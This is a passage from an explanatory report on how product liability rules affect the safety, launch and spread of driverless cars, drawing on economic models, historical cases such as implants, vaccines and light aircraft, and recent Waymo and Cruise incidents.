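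A minimum safety standard, which bans sales until the car is safe enough, had almost the same effects. The company spent more on early research, and a well-chosen standard combined with a β of 0 did better than a β of 0 alone. Under a standard, however, the company can't launch early by agreeing to pay.

Both rules require an official or a judge to know a new car's true crash rate and set a sensible standard, while setting β to 0 doesn't require knowing that rate. In the model, the benefit rises and then falls as the standard gets stricter, so a badly chosen standard can delay cars that would have done more good than harm.

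### Safer cars, but fewer of them

*Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the launch date but models traffic in more detail. A policymaker first chooses β and how much to spend on roadside technology that lets autonomous cars communicate. A single company then chooses the price and safety of its autonomous car, and each consumer buys either that car or a human-driven one. The policymaker wants to minimise the cost of crashes and roadside equipment, and gives no weight to convenience or profits.

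Let *Q* be the fraction of cars that are autonomous, and *k* the chance that an autonomous car causes a crash when it meets another car. Let *g* be the chance that a human driver causes a crash on meeting an autonomous car, and *G* the chance on meeting another human driver. Ignoring the roadside technology, the number of crashes is proportional to

*Q* × *k* + (1 − *Q*) × [*Q* × *g* + (1 − *Q*) × *G*].

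A higher β changes this sum in two ways. Each crash costs the company more, so it invests more in safety and *k* falls (the safety effect). The company also raises its price, so *Q* falls and more people drive themselves (the quantity effect). Buyers will pay somewhat more for a car that leaves them liable for less, but not enough to offset the price increase, because they would not have paid their full liability anyway.

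Which effect is larger depends on how expensive it is to make the car safer. If it is cheap, the company has already made the car much safer and more research prevents few further crashes, whereas if it is expensive, many avoidable crashes remain and more research prevents more of them. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, with human drivers causing 5 crashes per 1,000 encounters with autonomous cars and 6 per 1,000 encounters with one another.

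| | Crashes an autonomous car causes per 1,000 encounters | Share of cars that are autonomous | All crashes per 1,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap safety, β = 0 | 3.0 | 40% | 4.56 |
| Cheap safety, β = 1 | 2.9 | 35% | 4.69 |
| Expensive safety, β = 0 | 5.0 | 40% | 5.36 |
| Expensive safety, β = 1 | 3.5 | 35% | 4.90 |

Full liability reduces total crashes when safety is expensive, but when safety is cheap it increases them, even though it makes each autonomous car slightly safer. Dawid and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved their model on a computer. The best β was 0 when safety was cheap and 1 when it was expensive, and it rose with cost in between.

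They repeated the calculation with other parameter values, checking six results under each of ten changes, and 59 of the 60 checks agreed with the original. In the exception, consumers saw the two kinds of car as close substitutes, and full liability increased crashes even if safety was expensive, because a small rise in price led many buyers to choose the human-driven car. This is relevant to taxis, because a driverless taxi and an ordinary Uber are probably closer substitutes than two cars that people own.

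The choice between setting β at 0 and at 1 may not matter much. In Dawid and colleagues' example, owners pay about 89 percent of the damage they are liable for. Moving β from 0 to 1 therefore raises the autonomous side's cost share only from 89 to 100 percent, compared with a rise from 56 to 100 percent in the earlier model. Dawid and colleagues picked their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to a real market, so the size of the effect is not very informative, though its direction may be right.

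In practice, lawmakers can't observe what it would cost to make a car even safer. A company that says safety is cheap is asking for low liability on the ground that it would be careful anyway, and it knows much more about its own costs than a court does. Lawmakers can't infer the cost from a very safe car either, since its maker may have found safety cheap or may have spent heavily because it expected to pay for crashes.

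In the 2024 model, more liability always leads to more safety spending, while in the 2022 model it reduces that spending at first. The two results are compatible because the company in the 2024 model makes only one decision about safety, so there is no early period in which research could lag. That decision corresponds roughly to the later years of the 2022 model, when a higher β also leads to safer cars.

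### A safer autonomous car also helps its rivals

Suppose a human driver runs a stop sign and a driverless taxi brakes in time. The taxi's passengers are not hurt, so the human driver avoids a claim. Better software in the taxi therefore reduces what human drivers can expect to pay for driving badly, or at least for making an occasional mistake.

As autonomous cars improve, people who drive themselves cause and pay for fewer crashes, so they have less reason to buy an autonomous car. Dawid and colleagues call this the rival externality. In their example, a human driver causes a crash in 6 percent of encounters with other human drivers. In encounters with autonomous cars, the figure is 7 percent when those cars are crude and falls towards 3 percent as they improve.

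The benefit to human drivers is negligible when there are few autonomous cars, because a human driver rarely meets one. At that stage, making the cars safer mostly attracts buyers. As autonomous cars spread and improve, further research mainly helps them avoid other people's mistakes, and human drivers benefit more. Dawid and colleagues proved that beyond some level of safety, making the autonomous car safer reduces the company's sales. If research is cheap, the company may go past that point anyway, because it sells so many cars that it saves more on crash costs than it loses from the lost sales.

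Liability can't correct this, at least as the model defines it, because β applies only to crashes that the autonomous car causes. When the taxi avoids a crash that the other driver would have caused, the company saves nothing in liability, whatever the value of β, and it can't charge the other driver for the benefit. The company's reward is therefore smaller than the total benefit to everyone on the road, and the gap widens as autonomous cars become more common.

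In the model, the policymaker can raise the low number of autonomous cars a little by paying for roadside technology, which prevents crashes between these cars and makes them cheaper to run. Over the range where the best β rises with the cost of safety, the best amount to spend on the technology also rises, which makes up for some of the sales lost because of liability.

### When the company keeps the cars

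In both models, people buy autonomous cars and are liable for part of the damage the cars do, but the driverless taxi business works differently. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that Waymo is the legal operator in every market it serves. Even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics, Waymo remains responsible for the driving system. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run electric robotaxi fleets, describes them as moving rapidly from pilots to large commercial services. Di and colleagues expected fleets to come before private ownership because the vehicles are expensive.

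Dawid and colleagues argued that sharing cars would not change their results, provided that people take about the same number of rides. The price in the model can be the price of a ride, and *Q* can be the number of rides. This works for demand but not for liability, because a taxi passenger is not liable to a pedestrian whom the taxi hits. In both models, a company with a β of 0 still invests in safety because its customers expect to face claims and will pay less for a dangerous car. If the customers were passengers instead of owners, a β of 0 would leave nobody in the transaction with a financial reason to protect pedestrians. Passengers would still care about their own safety, which would protect other people to some extent, but the models' case for a β of 0 does not apply to driverless taxis.

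If one company builds the driving system, another runs the fleet, and both can pay claims in full, it matters little which of them is liable. Dawid and Muehlheusser pointed out that if owners paid everything they were liable for, any change in β would lead to an equal change in price and leave sales and profits as they were. A fleet company that can pay claims in full is such an owner. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models AI developers and the firms that build products on their systems, has a similar result. In one case, a developer that becomes liable charges higher access fees, and nobody's investment or profit changes.

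The autonomous side's cost share is then 100 percent, however the two companies divide it. In the 2022 model, with its chosen parameters, a company facing that share would never launch, but Waymo accepted liability and launched. The model's first autonomous cars also crash more often than conventional ones, whereas Waymo's had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, according to a March 2026 company update that Changing Lanes reports. The model's result likely differs from Waymo's decision in part because the model assumes both kinds of car cost the same to produce and leaves out the saving from not paying a driver, for which Di and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.80 a mile.

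A real company that runs a fleet can also update the software of every car after launch. In the 2022 model, a car keeps the crash rate it had on the day of sale, for an average of about 15 years. Huberts, Dawid and Kort, in *Smart products and R&D*, study a monopolist that can update its product after launch but doesn't know how long its research will take or how well it will turn out. Updates make an early launch less harmful, because the first cars become safer. They also strengthen the case for liability, since a company that has already sold its cars gains little from making them safer unless it pays for their crashes.

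### Competition and reputation

Competing companies would sell more cars at lower prices than a monopolist, so the argument that liability shrinks an already small market would be weaker. They would also have smaller profits with which to recover research costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, notes that in traditional models of product liability, the best liability rule depends surprisingly little on the number of competitors. This finding is more reassuring about how carefully a company makes each car than about when it launches. Unlike a monopolist, a company with competitors may lose customers to a rival if it waits until its car is safer.

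*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models several firms and also finds that liability has two opposing effects on safety investment. It encourages investment by making each unsafe product more expensive for the developer, but discourages it by lowering profits. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of cost that accidents impose. The model is not about cars and does not include a launch date, but it suggests that the two effects can conflict even when there is more than one seller.

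Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, also assumed a monopolist but varied the liability law. Their robot can work autonomously in some conditions and needs a human operator in the rest, and research widens the conditions in which it can work alone. They compared every combination of strict liability and negligence for the manufacturer and the operator. Every combination led both to take the right amount of care, but none reliably led to the right amount of research or the right number of robots. The manufacturer could do too much research or too little. Langlais and Li concluded that liability law is the wrong tool for problems caused by market power. If they are right, the 2022 model's argument against liability is partly an argument for more competition.

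Neither car model includes reputation. In both, a crash costs the company only what the law makes it pay and what well-informed buyers knock off the price. Real customers don't know a new car's crash rate, and they react to the news. Dawid and Muehlheusser quote Dieter Zetsche, then the chief executive of Daimler, who thought that the public would not tolerate autonomous cars even if they caused only a tenth as many deaths as conventional cars. If he was right, no sensible company would launch a car that crashes more often than a conventional one, whatever the liability rule. The early launch that makes a β of 0 look attractive in the 2022 model would not happen, and liability would delay the launch by less. Fear of bad publicity would also encourage companies to invest in safety without any threat of a lawsuit. But it would mainly encourage them to prevent the deaths and serious injuries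 that reporters write about, and much less the broken wrists and dented doors that result from most crashes.

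## Whether liability has kept safer products off the market

Models can show how liability might delay a safer car or shrink its market, but not how often this happens. The best evidence comes from industries that faced heavy liability long before driverless cars existed, mainly drugs, medical devices, vaccines and light aircraft.

McGuire (1988), in *The impact of product liability*, reported on a survey of 500 chief executives by the Conference Board, a business research group. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank critical of liability without fault, four in ten said that product liability had a major impact on their companies. A third of the firms had cancelled the launch of a new product because of it. But risk managers surveyed by the Conference Board a year earlier said that liability hardly affected revenue or market share. Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview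 and Perspectives*, the opening chapter of a National Academy of Engineering book, noted the contradiction and concluded that each side of the debate could find plenty of support.

Both groups may have answered honestly. Risk managers deal with claims over products the company sells, while chief executives may remember products it decided not to sell. But executives also had a reason to exaggerate, because industry was asking Congress to limit liability. A cancelled launch is also a loss only if the product was worth having, since liability is meant to keep dangerous products off the market.

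### Liability and research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared actual research spending at large US manufacturers in several industries between 1980 and 1984. They measured each firm's exposure to liability by the cost of its product liability insurance. At low and moderate insurance costs, firms with more liability spent more on research relative to their sales. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims.

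However, the direction of causation is uncertain. A company that develops many new products may face more claims because its products are new. Viscusi acknowledged this difficulty in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a later article for the Cato Institute, and interpreted the results more pessimistically. Industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs, which Viscusi thought was consistent with courts disliking new technology. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of deployment, because a company might spend more to test a product for longer before selling it.

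Liability can also create demand for safer products. Galasso and Luo's literature review *Punishing Robots* (2019) describes their earlier study of US states that capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. The caps reduced doctors' liability, and patenting of medical devices fell by 15 percent on average, with the largest declines in the fields where malpractice claims were most common. Doctors who expected to pay less for mistakes probably had less reason to buy monitors and diagnostic tools that prevent them. Human drivers who pay for little of the harm they cause similarly have little reason to switch to a safer car.

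### Implants and the suppliers who withdrew

The clearest case of liability suppressing useful products involved materials for medical implants. Vitek, which made a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread failures, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont eventually won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, when its revenue from the implants had been only a few thousand dollars. In response, many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind.

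Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the lawsuits' effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those were the subject of the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices.

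Patenting might have fallen because patients became afraid of implants, so Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American companies fell relative to patenting by foreign ones, which suggests that the shortage of materials was a major cause. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any injuries that those devices would have caused.

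Something similar could happen to driverless cars if a small developer went bankrupt after a serious crash. The victims might sue the company that made its sensors or computer chips. If driverless cars were a tiny part of that supplier's business, it might stop selling to driverless car developers altogether. This is less likely when the developer can pay its own claims, as Waymo can with backing from its parent company, Alphabet.

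Lawsuits against device makers had a smaller effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Rivals in that category also applied less often. But applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other categories were unaffected, and the companies' patenting did not slow. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

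The study also used a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected devices approved under the strictest federal review from state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices became less common, which confirmed the link between litigation and fewer new products.

Lawyers can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Jones and Hunziker reported that this made car engineers hesitate even to discuss safety improvements. The problem could be worse for companies with driverless fleets, because they update their software often and lawyers could use each update as evidence against the previous version.

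### Why the effect differs between industries

A simple model in *Punishing Robots* explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Suppose a company sells an old product and could develop a new one. Let *bO* and *bN* be the profits on the old and new products before liability, *rO* and *rN* the chances that each injures someone, and *H* the company's expected liability cost per injury. The company's incentive to develop the new product is

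(*bN* − *bO*) + (*rO* − *rN*) × *H*.

If a company's old product injures three in 10,000 customers, its new one injures one in 10,000, and each injury costs the company $1 million in liability, switching to the new product saves $200 per customer. Doubling the liability per injury doubles the saving. More liability therefore encourages the company to develop products that are safer than its existing ones and discourages it from developing riskier ones.

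How liability affects the decision to launch driverless cars depends on whose old product they replace. Waymo never ran a fleet of human-driven taxis, so replacing human drivers doesn't reduce its own liability. Its *rO* is zero, so a higher *H* always makes launching less attractive, even if the drivers it replaces are far more dangerous. A delivery company that already pays for its employees' crashes has a positive *rO*. If its liability goes up for both kinds of vehicle, it has more reason to switch to the safer one. Carmakers are closer to Waymo's position, because they pay for little of the harm caused by people driving their cars.

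The size of the liability relative to revenue also matters. Merrell Dow sold Bendectin, the only drug approved in the United States for morning sickness. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) reports that the company stopped making it after legal expenses nearly equalled annual sales, although the company had not yet lost a case. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Yet across the drug industry, awards in federal courts peaked at only 0.05 percent of sales. That figure excludes settlements, legal fees and state court awards, but it still shows how liability can make one product unprofitable even when the industry as a whole can afford it.

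Driverless taxis seem to lie between these extremes. Smith's estimate of 8 cents a mile is about 7 percent of what an ordinary Uber ride in Atlanta cost per mile. That cost could affect how many taxis a company runs, but it is far below the level at which Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin.

Courts may also treat an uncertain risk more harshly than a familiar one. Viscusi asked a group of state judges to advise a drug company that could market either of two drugs. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been zero or as high as one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 percent of the judges preferred to market the old one, explaining that companies get less blame for well-known hazards. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical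 Devices*, concluded that executives' expectations about lawsuits matter, as well as what courts do. A company may therefore hold back a safer driverless car because it fears verdicts that courts would not impose.

### Childhood vaccines

In the 1980s, lawsuits disrupted the supply of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Parents blamed the whooping cough component for brain damage, a link that later research did not support. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), two legal economists sceptical of the benefits of product liability, cite Richard Manning's figures on the lawsuits. The manufacturers faced an average of two a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987.

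The Supreme Court described the effects of lawsuits over the DTP vaccine in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar around 1980 to more than $11 in 1986, of which Lederle set aside about $8 for liability. The vaccine did not change during these years, so the extra lawsuits brought no visible gain in safety.

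Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now claim first from a federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, without having to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. They can reject the decision on their claim and sue, but only on limited grounds.

Manufacturers stayed in the market after the Act took effect, and the shortages eased. In the 1990s, after lawsuits had peaked and Congress had reduced liability, they introduced a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects.

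But the Act was not the only cause. Japan had used the newer type of vaccine since 1981, so much of the research was already done. Government policy was also increasing demand. A 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein found that three policies to encourage the use of existing vaccines led to two and a half times as many clinical trials of new ones. One was the compensation fund. The other two, a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and a decision that Medicare would pay for flu vaccination, did not change liability. Several childhood vaccines also ran short again in the early 2000s, even though the Act still protected manufacturers. Few companies made each vaccine, so there could still be a shortage if one of them had trouble or left.

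The vaccine case is still good evidence that liability can drive a useful product off the market, because a $3 claim reserve on a 50-cent product would change any company's plans, and $8 was much more. It is weaker evidence that reducing liability is enough to produce better products.

### Light aircraft

Small planes can fly for decades, and until 1994 their manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had sold. AVweb's *GARA*, a report for pilots, notes that lawsuits had involved planes more than 40 years old. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that one group of investors decided not to buy Piper partly because of its liability.

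The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, calculated that the Act immediately covered 65 percent of the fleet. A typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 by 2001. Cessna, Beech and a reorganised Piper resumed production.

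The law review article *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008) reports that manufacturers generally consider the Act an unqualified success, and describes the frustration of crash victims. Unlike the vaccine Act, this Act created no fund for the people who lost their right to sue.

The timing suggests that liability was only part of the problem. American shipments fell from about 17,800 planes in 1978 to about 4,300 in 1982, according to the manufacturers' trade association. Those were years of expensive fuel, high interest rates and recession, and liability costs did not reach $210 million until 1986. Shipments were down to about 900 in 1994. By 2000, after a long economic boom, they had recovered to about 2,800, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

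It is also unclear why ending liability for old planes would persuade a company to build new ones. Cessna would have been liable for a plane it sold in 1970 whether or not it built another. The Act reduced the expected liability for a new plane, but only for claims 18 or more years away. At 10 percent interest, a dollar of claims in the nineteenth year is worth about 16 cents today. The Act probably helped more by making the companies safer to invest in. AOPA expected the number of planes for which Piper was responsible to fall by 80 percent. Driverless taxi companies have no old fleets of this kind, and they can retire their cars whenever they like.

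Fatal accident rates fell steeply in the 1950s and 1960s, before strict liability applied to aircraft manufacturers, and more slowly in the next two decades. The slowdown may only mean that the easiest improvements came first. But Nelson and Drews, in a 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that strict liability increased the accident rate by depressing sales of new planes, which kept pilots flying older and more dangerous ones. This is the historical evidence that most closely matches the argument about driverless cars.

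Helland and Tabarrok studied how owners reacted, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft covering 1982 to 2003. They found that accidents became less likely once a plane turned 18 and the right to sue expired. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes their later estimate of a 13.6 percent reduction. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people who fly it. Owners flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This benefit would not carry over to driverless taxis, because passengers have almost no control over whether the taxi crashes.

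### Driverless taxis without a liability shield

Congress has not passed a law for driverless cars like the vaccine or aircraft Act, but companies have expanded anyway. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). By mid-November it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

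Waymo has also found insurers willing to work with it. *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (Herger, 2026) describes an agreement with Allianz Partners that covers fleet insurance, liability protection and claims handling in Europe. In the United States, Waymo has to meet each state's insurance requirements, including California's $5 million minimum. Alphabet has long combined Waymo's results with those of its other experimental businesses, so outsiders can't calculate from its accounts what Waymo pays per mile in premiums and claims.

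Waymo's growth is weak evidence about how liability affects less safe fleets. A company that pays the full cost of its crashes has lower crash costs than human drivers who pay 40 percent of theirs only if its cars are more than 60 percent safer. Waymo appears to be past that point, based on its reported 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, though that is only a rough measure of harm. A rival whose cars were 30 percent safer than human drivers would be well short of it. Liability would make that rival's cars more expensive to run, even though they too would prevent injuries.

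### Cruise and the freeway suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American competitor until 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, which left Cruise as the obvious party to compensate her.

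Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct their software. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

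Damages explain little of this directly. Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, and fines added roughly $2 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the settlement was about a thousandth of its investment. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, since it could no longer carry passengers and its rivals could. The taxi had also failed to recognise that a person was underneath it, a technical problem Cruise would have had to fix under any liability rule.

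Waymo's freeway suspension is a clearer case of regulation, rather than liability, restricting driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because their software could not reliably handle a closed road. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while its taxis kept running on city streets. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, which would mean there was nobody to compensate.

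Fear of liability may still have influenced Waymo's decision to extend the pause to other states. Once a company knows about a fault, a jury is likely to punish it heavily for a later crash with the same cause. Lawsuits can also produce publicity that worries regulators and customers. John Graham, whose research Polinsky and Shavell summarise, examined five vehicle safety problems and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation. Lawsuits were never necessary for the improvements but sometimes sped them up.

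Bad publicity can hurt a manufacturer's sales even when its product is not at fault. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent between 1985 and 1988 after reports of its cars accelerating suddenly, although a federal study attributed the incidents to driver error. A manufacturer can suffer such losses without paying any damages, so a legal shield would not prevent them.

These events show the effects of regulators and publicity more clearly than the effects of liability. A regulator can stop a fleet in an afternoon, and reporters will write about it. Expected damages affect decisions made years earlier, such as how many cars to order or whether to enter a second city. If Waymo ordered 2,000 fewer cars because of its insurance costs, it would not announce the decision.

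### Companies that never started

Almost all this evidence comes from companies that were already in business. Viscusi and Moore studied large manufacturers, the device litigation study followed 45 leading firms, and the Conference Board questioned people who already ran companies. None of these studies would include an engineer who gave up on a driverless delivery business because no insurer would cover it, or an investor who decided not to fund one.

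Existing companies can also stay out of the driverless market in ways that are hard to detect. A carmaker may sell driver-assistance software that requires constant supervision partly because the human driver then remains responsible for many crashes, or because the software isn't good enough to drive alone. When Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022, Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Technical difficulty and cost seem enough to explain the closure, though concern about liability may also have contributed.

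Waymo is a poor guide to what smaller companies would do, because few others could absorb a large verdict or wait years for a profit. Comparing states would not isolate the effect of liability either. California requires far more insurance than Texas, but the two also differ in their regulators, roads and demand for taxis. The implant study could isolate that effect because suppliers' risk rose suddenly and foreign companies provided a comparison. A similar study of driverless cars would require a state to change its liability rule suddenly while keeping its permit rules the same. Researchers would also need to count the companies that applied to enter, as well as the cars already on the road.

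## Whose fault is a crash when software drives

What a driverless fleet pays depends on which crashes the law charges to it. The cents-per-mile example counted the harm that each kind of vehicle "causes", but a vehicle can be connected to a crash in four different ways:

- It is *in* a crash if it hits something or something hits it.
- It *starts* a crash if its own movement begins the sequence of events that ends in the collision.
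- It is *at fault* if it broke a traffic rule or fell short of some other standard of driving.
- It *could have avoided* a crash if braking, steering or waiting would have prevented the collision in the time available.

A taxi that swerves to miss a child and scrapes a parked car has started a crash but is probably not at fault. A taxi with the right of way may be able to avoid a driver who runs a stop sign, even though it did nothing to create the danger.

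### Four real crashes

In June 2026, a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo taxi from behind while the taxi was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents involving robots, includes Waymo's report to NHTSA. Waymo had to report the crash, regardless of fault, because someone involved went to hospital. Counts of such reports therefore include it as a serious-injury crash involving an autonomous vehicle.

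The next month in Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front of a Waymo taxi. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the pedestrian suffered a serious injury and two of the taxi's riders reported less serious ones.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes two crashes of test cars with a human operator on board. In one, in San Francisco in 2017, a Cruise car began to change lanes and then returned to its own lane, where a motorcyclist riding between lanes ran into it. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, who sued General Motors anyway and got a settlement.

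In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road at night. A human driver would probably not have seen her in time. The car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking and the operator was watching a television show on her phone. A car going 40 miles an hour covers about 350 feet in six seconds and can stop in less than half that distance.

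| Crash | Did the vehicle start it? | Was it at fault? | Could it have avoided the crash? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scottsdale, 2026 | No | No | Probably not, since it was standing at a red light |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | No | No | Unclear from the report |
| San Francisco, 2017 | Disputed | No, according to the police | Possibly, by not beginning the lane change |
| Tempe, 2018 | Disputed, because she was crossing illegally | Arguably, because Uber had disabled its braking | Yes |

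A company that paid for every crash its vehicles were in would pay in all four cases, including for the injuries of the speeding driver in Scottsdale. When Volvo promised to accept liability for its self-driving cars, Marchant and Bazzi pointed out that it must have meant only crashes in which its car was at fault. Otherwise, anyone with a dented bumper could make Volvo pay for the repair by driving into one of its self-driving cars.

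The Scottsdale crash is fairly typical of the serious ones. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* (2025), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed about 45 reports of serious Waymo crashes over roughly six months. In more than half, the taxi was not moving, and in several others, another vehicle hit a moving taxi from behind. However, Waymo wrote the descriptions, and a taxi hit from behind may still share the blame with a driver who was following too closely, for example if the taxi braked hard for a plastic bag.

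### Why liability could rise as crashes fall

Marchant and Bazzi expected manufacturers to pay for most crashes in which the autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, and did not object. They were more worried about crashes that other people cause. An autonomous vehicle can detect hazards in the dark and in every direction, and can react faster than a person, so after almost any crash an injured person can argue that it should have detected the danger and avoided it. This argument applies to more crashes as the technology improves.

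The person who started the crash would still bear part of the blame. The injured person could also recover damages from the manufacturer by proving that a defect kept the vehicle from avoiding the crash. Carmakers already pay in a similar way for some injuries that a better-built car would have prevented.

The manufacturer's best answer would be that no human driver could have avoided the crash either. Marchant and Bazzi thought courts would probably compare the vehicle with other autonomous vehicles instead, because courts usually compare a product only with others of its kind. When plaintiffs sued Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, they cited the systems other carmakers had installed to let the brake override the accelerator. Toyota settled for $1.5 billion. A driverless taxi company could face the same argument whenever a rival's taxi would have stopped in time.

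An alternative software design also looks cheap under the risk-utility test, because a few more lines of code seem to cost almost nothing. But code that makes a taxi brake sooner for one motorcyclist also makes taxis brake sooner on millions of other trips, sometimes unnecessarily. A jury considering one injured motorcyclist can easily overlook the effect on those other trips.

These arguments show how a company could pay for crashes it did not start, but they do not show that it would pay more than human drivers do. Suppose a fleet of human-driven cars has 100 equally harmful crashes a year and its own drivers start 50 of them. If they pay 40 percent of the harm from those 50, they pay for the equivalent of 20 crashes. Autonomous vehicles replace the fleet and have only 40 crashes, of which they start 5 and other people start 35. The company pays in full for the 5. If *q* is the average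 share of the damages it pays in the other 35, its total is

5 + 35 × *q*.

| Share the company pays in crashes others start (*q*) | Equivalent number of crashes it pays for |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 |
| 25% | 13.8 |
| 43% | 20 |
| 100% | 40 |

A manufacturer's liability rises even in the first row. In the federal crash study that Marchant and Lindor used, investigators blamed the vehicle in only about 2 percent of crashes, so a conventional carmaker might pay for 2 of the original 100. But the choice between the two kinds of vehicle depends on the total that each one's maker and user pay. By that measure, the company pays more than the human drivers only if juries make it pay over 43 percent of the damages in crashes that other people start. That share would be high for crashes like the one in Scottsdale, but it is more plausible when the other driver is uninsured and state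 law lets the victim collect the whole award from the company.

The table also leaves out punitive damages, which juries add to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Marchant and Bazzi considered these the greatest liability risk for autonomous vehicles and noted that Smith's estimate of the industry's costs excluded them.

The number of people who sue depends largely on their lawyers, who usually pay for the case themselves and take a share of any award. A company that settles quickly to avoid bad publicity, as General Motors did with the motorcyclist, encourages more claims, and one large verdict can attract hundreds. But the company can correct a fault in every car at once, which should prevent the long series of similar crashes that has often supported mass lawsuits against carmakers.

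### What the vehicle's records can prove

An autonomous vehicle records far more about a crash than a human driver can remember. Marchant and Bazzi expected the injured person's experts to search these records for signs of a defect. In the Tempe crash, the records showed that the car had detected Herzberg. If a human driver had looked at her and failed to react, probably nobody would have known.

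The same records can also show that the company was not at fault. If the motorcyclist in San Francisco had claimed that the Cruise car swerved into him, the car's moment-by-moment record of its position and speed could have confirmed or refuted this. Ordinary crash claims often depend on two drivers' conflicting memories, but a company with a good recording does not have to settle just because a jury might believe the wrong account. Detailed records should reduce what the company pays for crashes like the one in Scottsdale.

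Vehicle recordings are less helpful for deciding whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash. A recording shows what the software did, but experts have to work out what different software would have done, usually by simulating the crash. They can run many simulations and show the jury the one in which nobody gets hurt. More detailed records make such a simulation easier to find, because they show every moment when the vehicle had information it might have used.

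The company also controls the records. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have key data from the car. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Courts can reliably use records to clear a company only if they and the injured people can get those records too.

### How people divide blame

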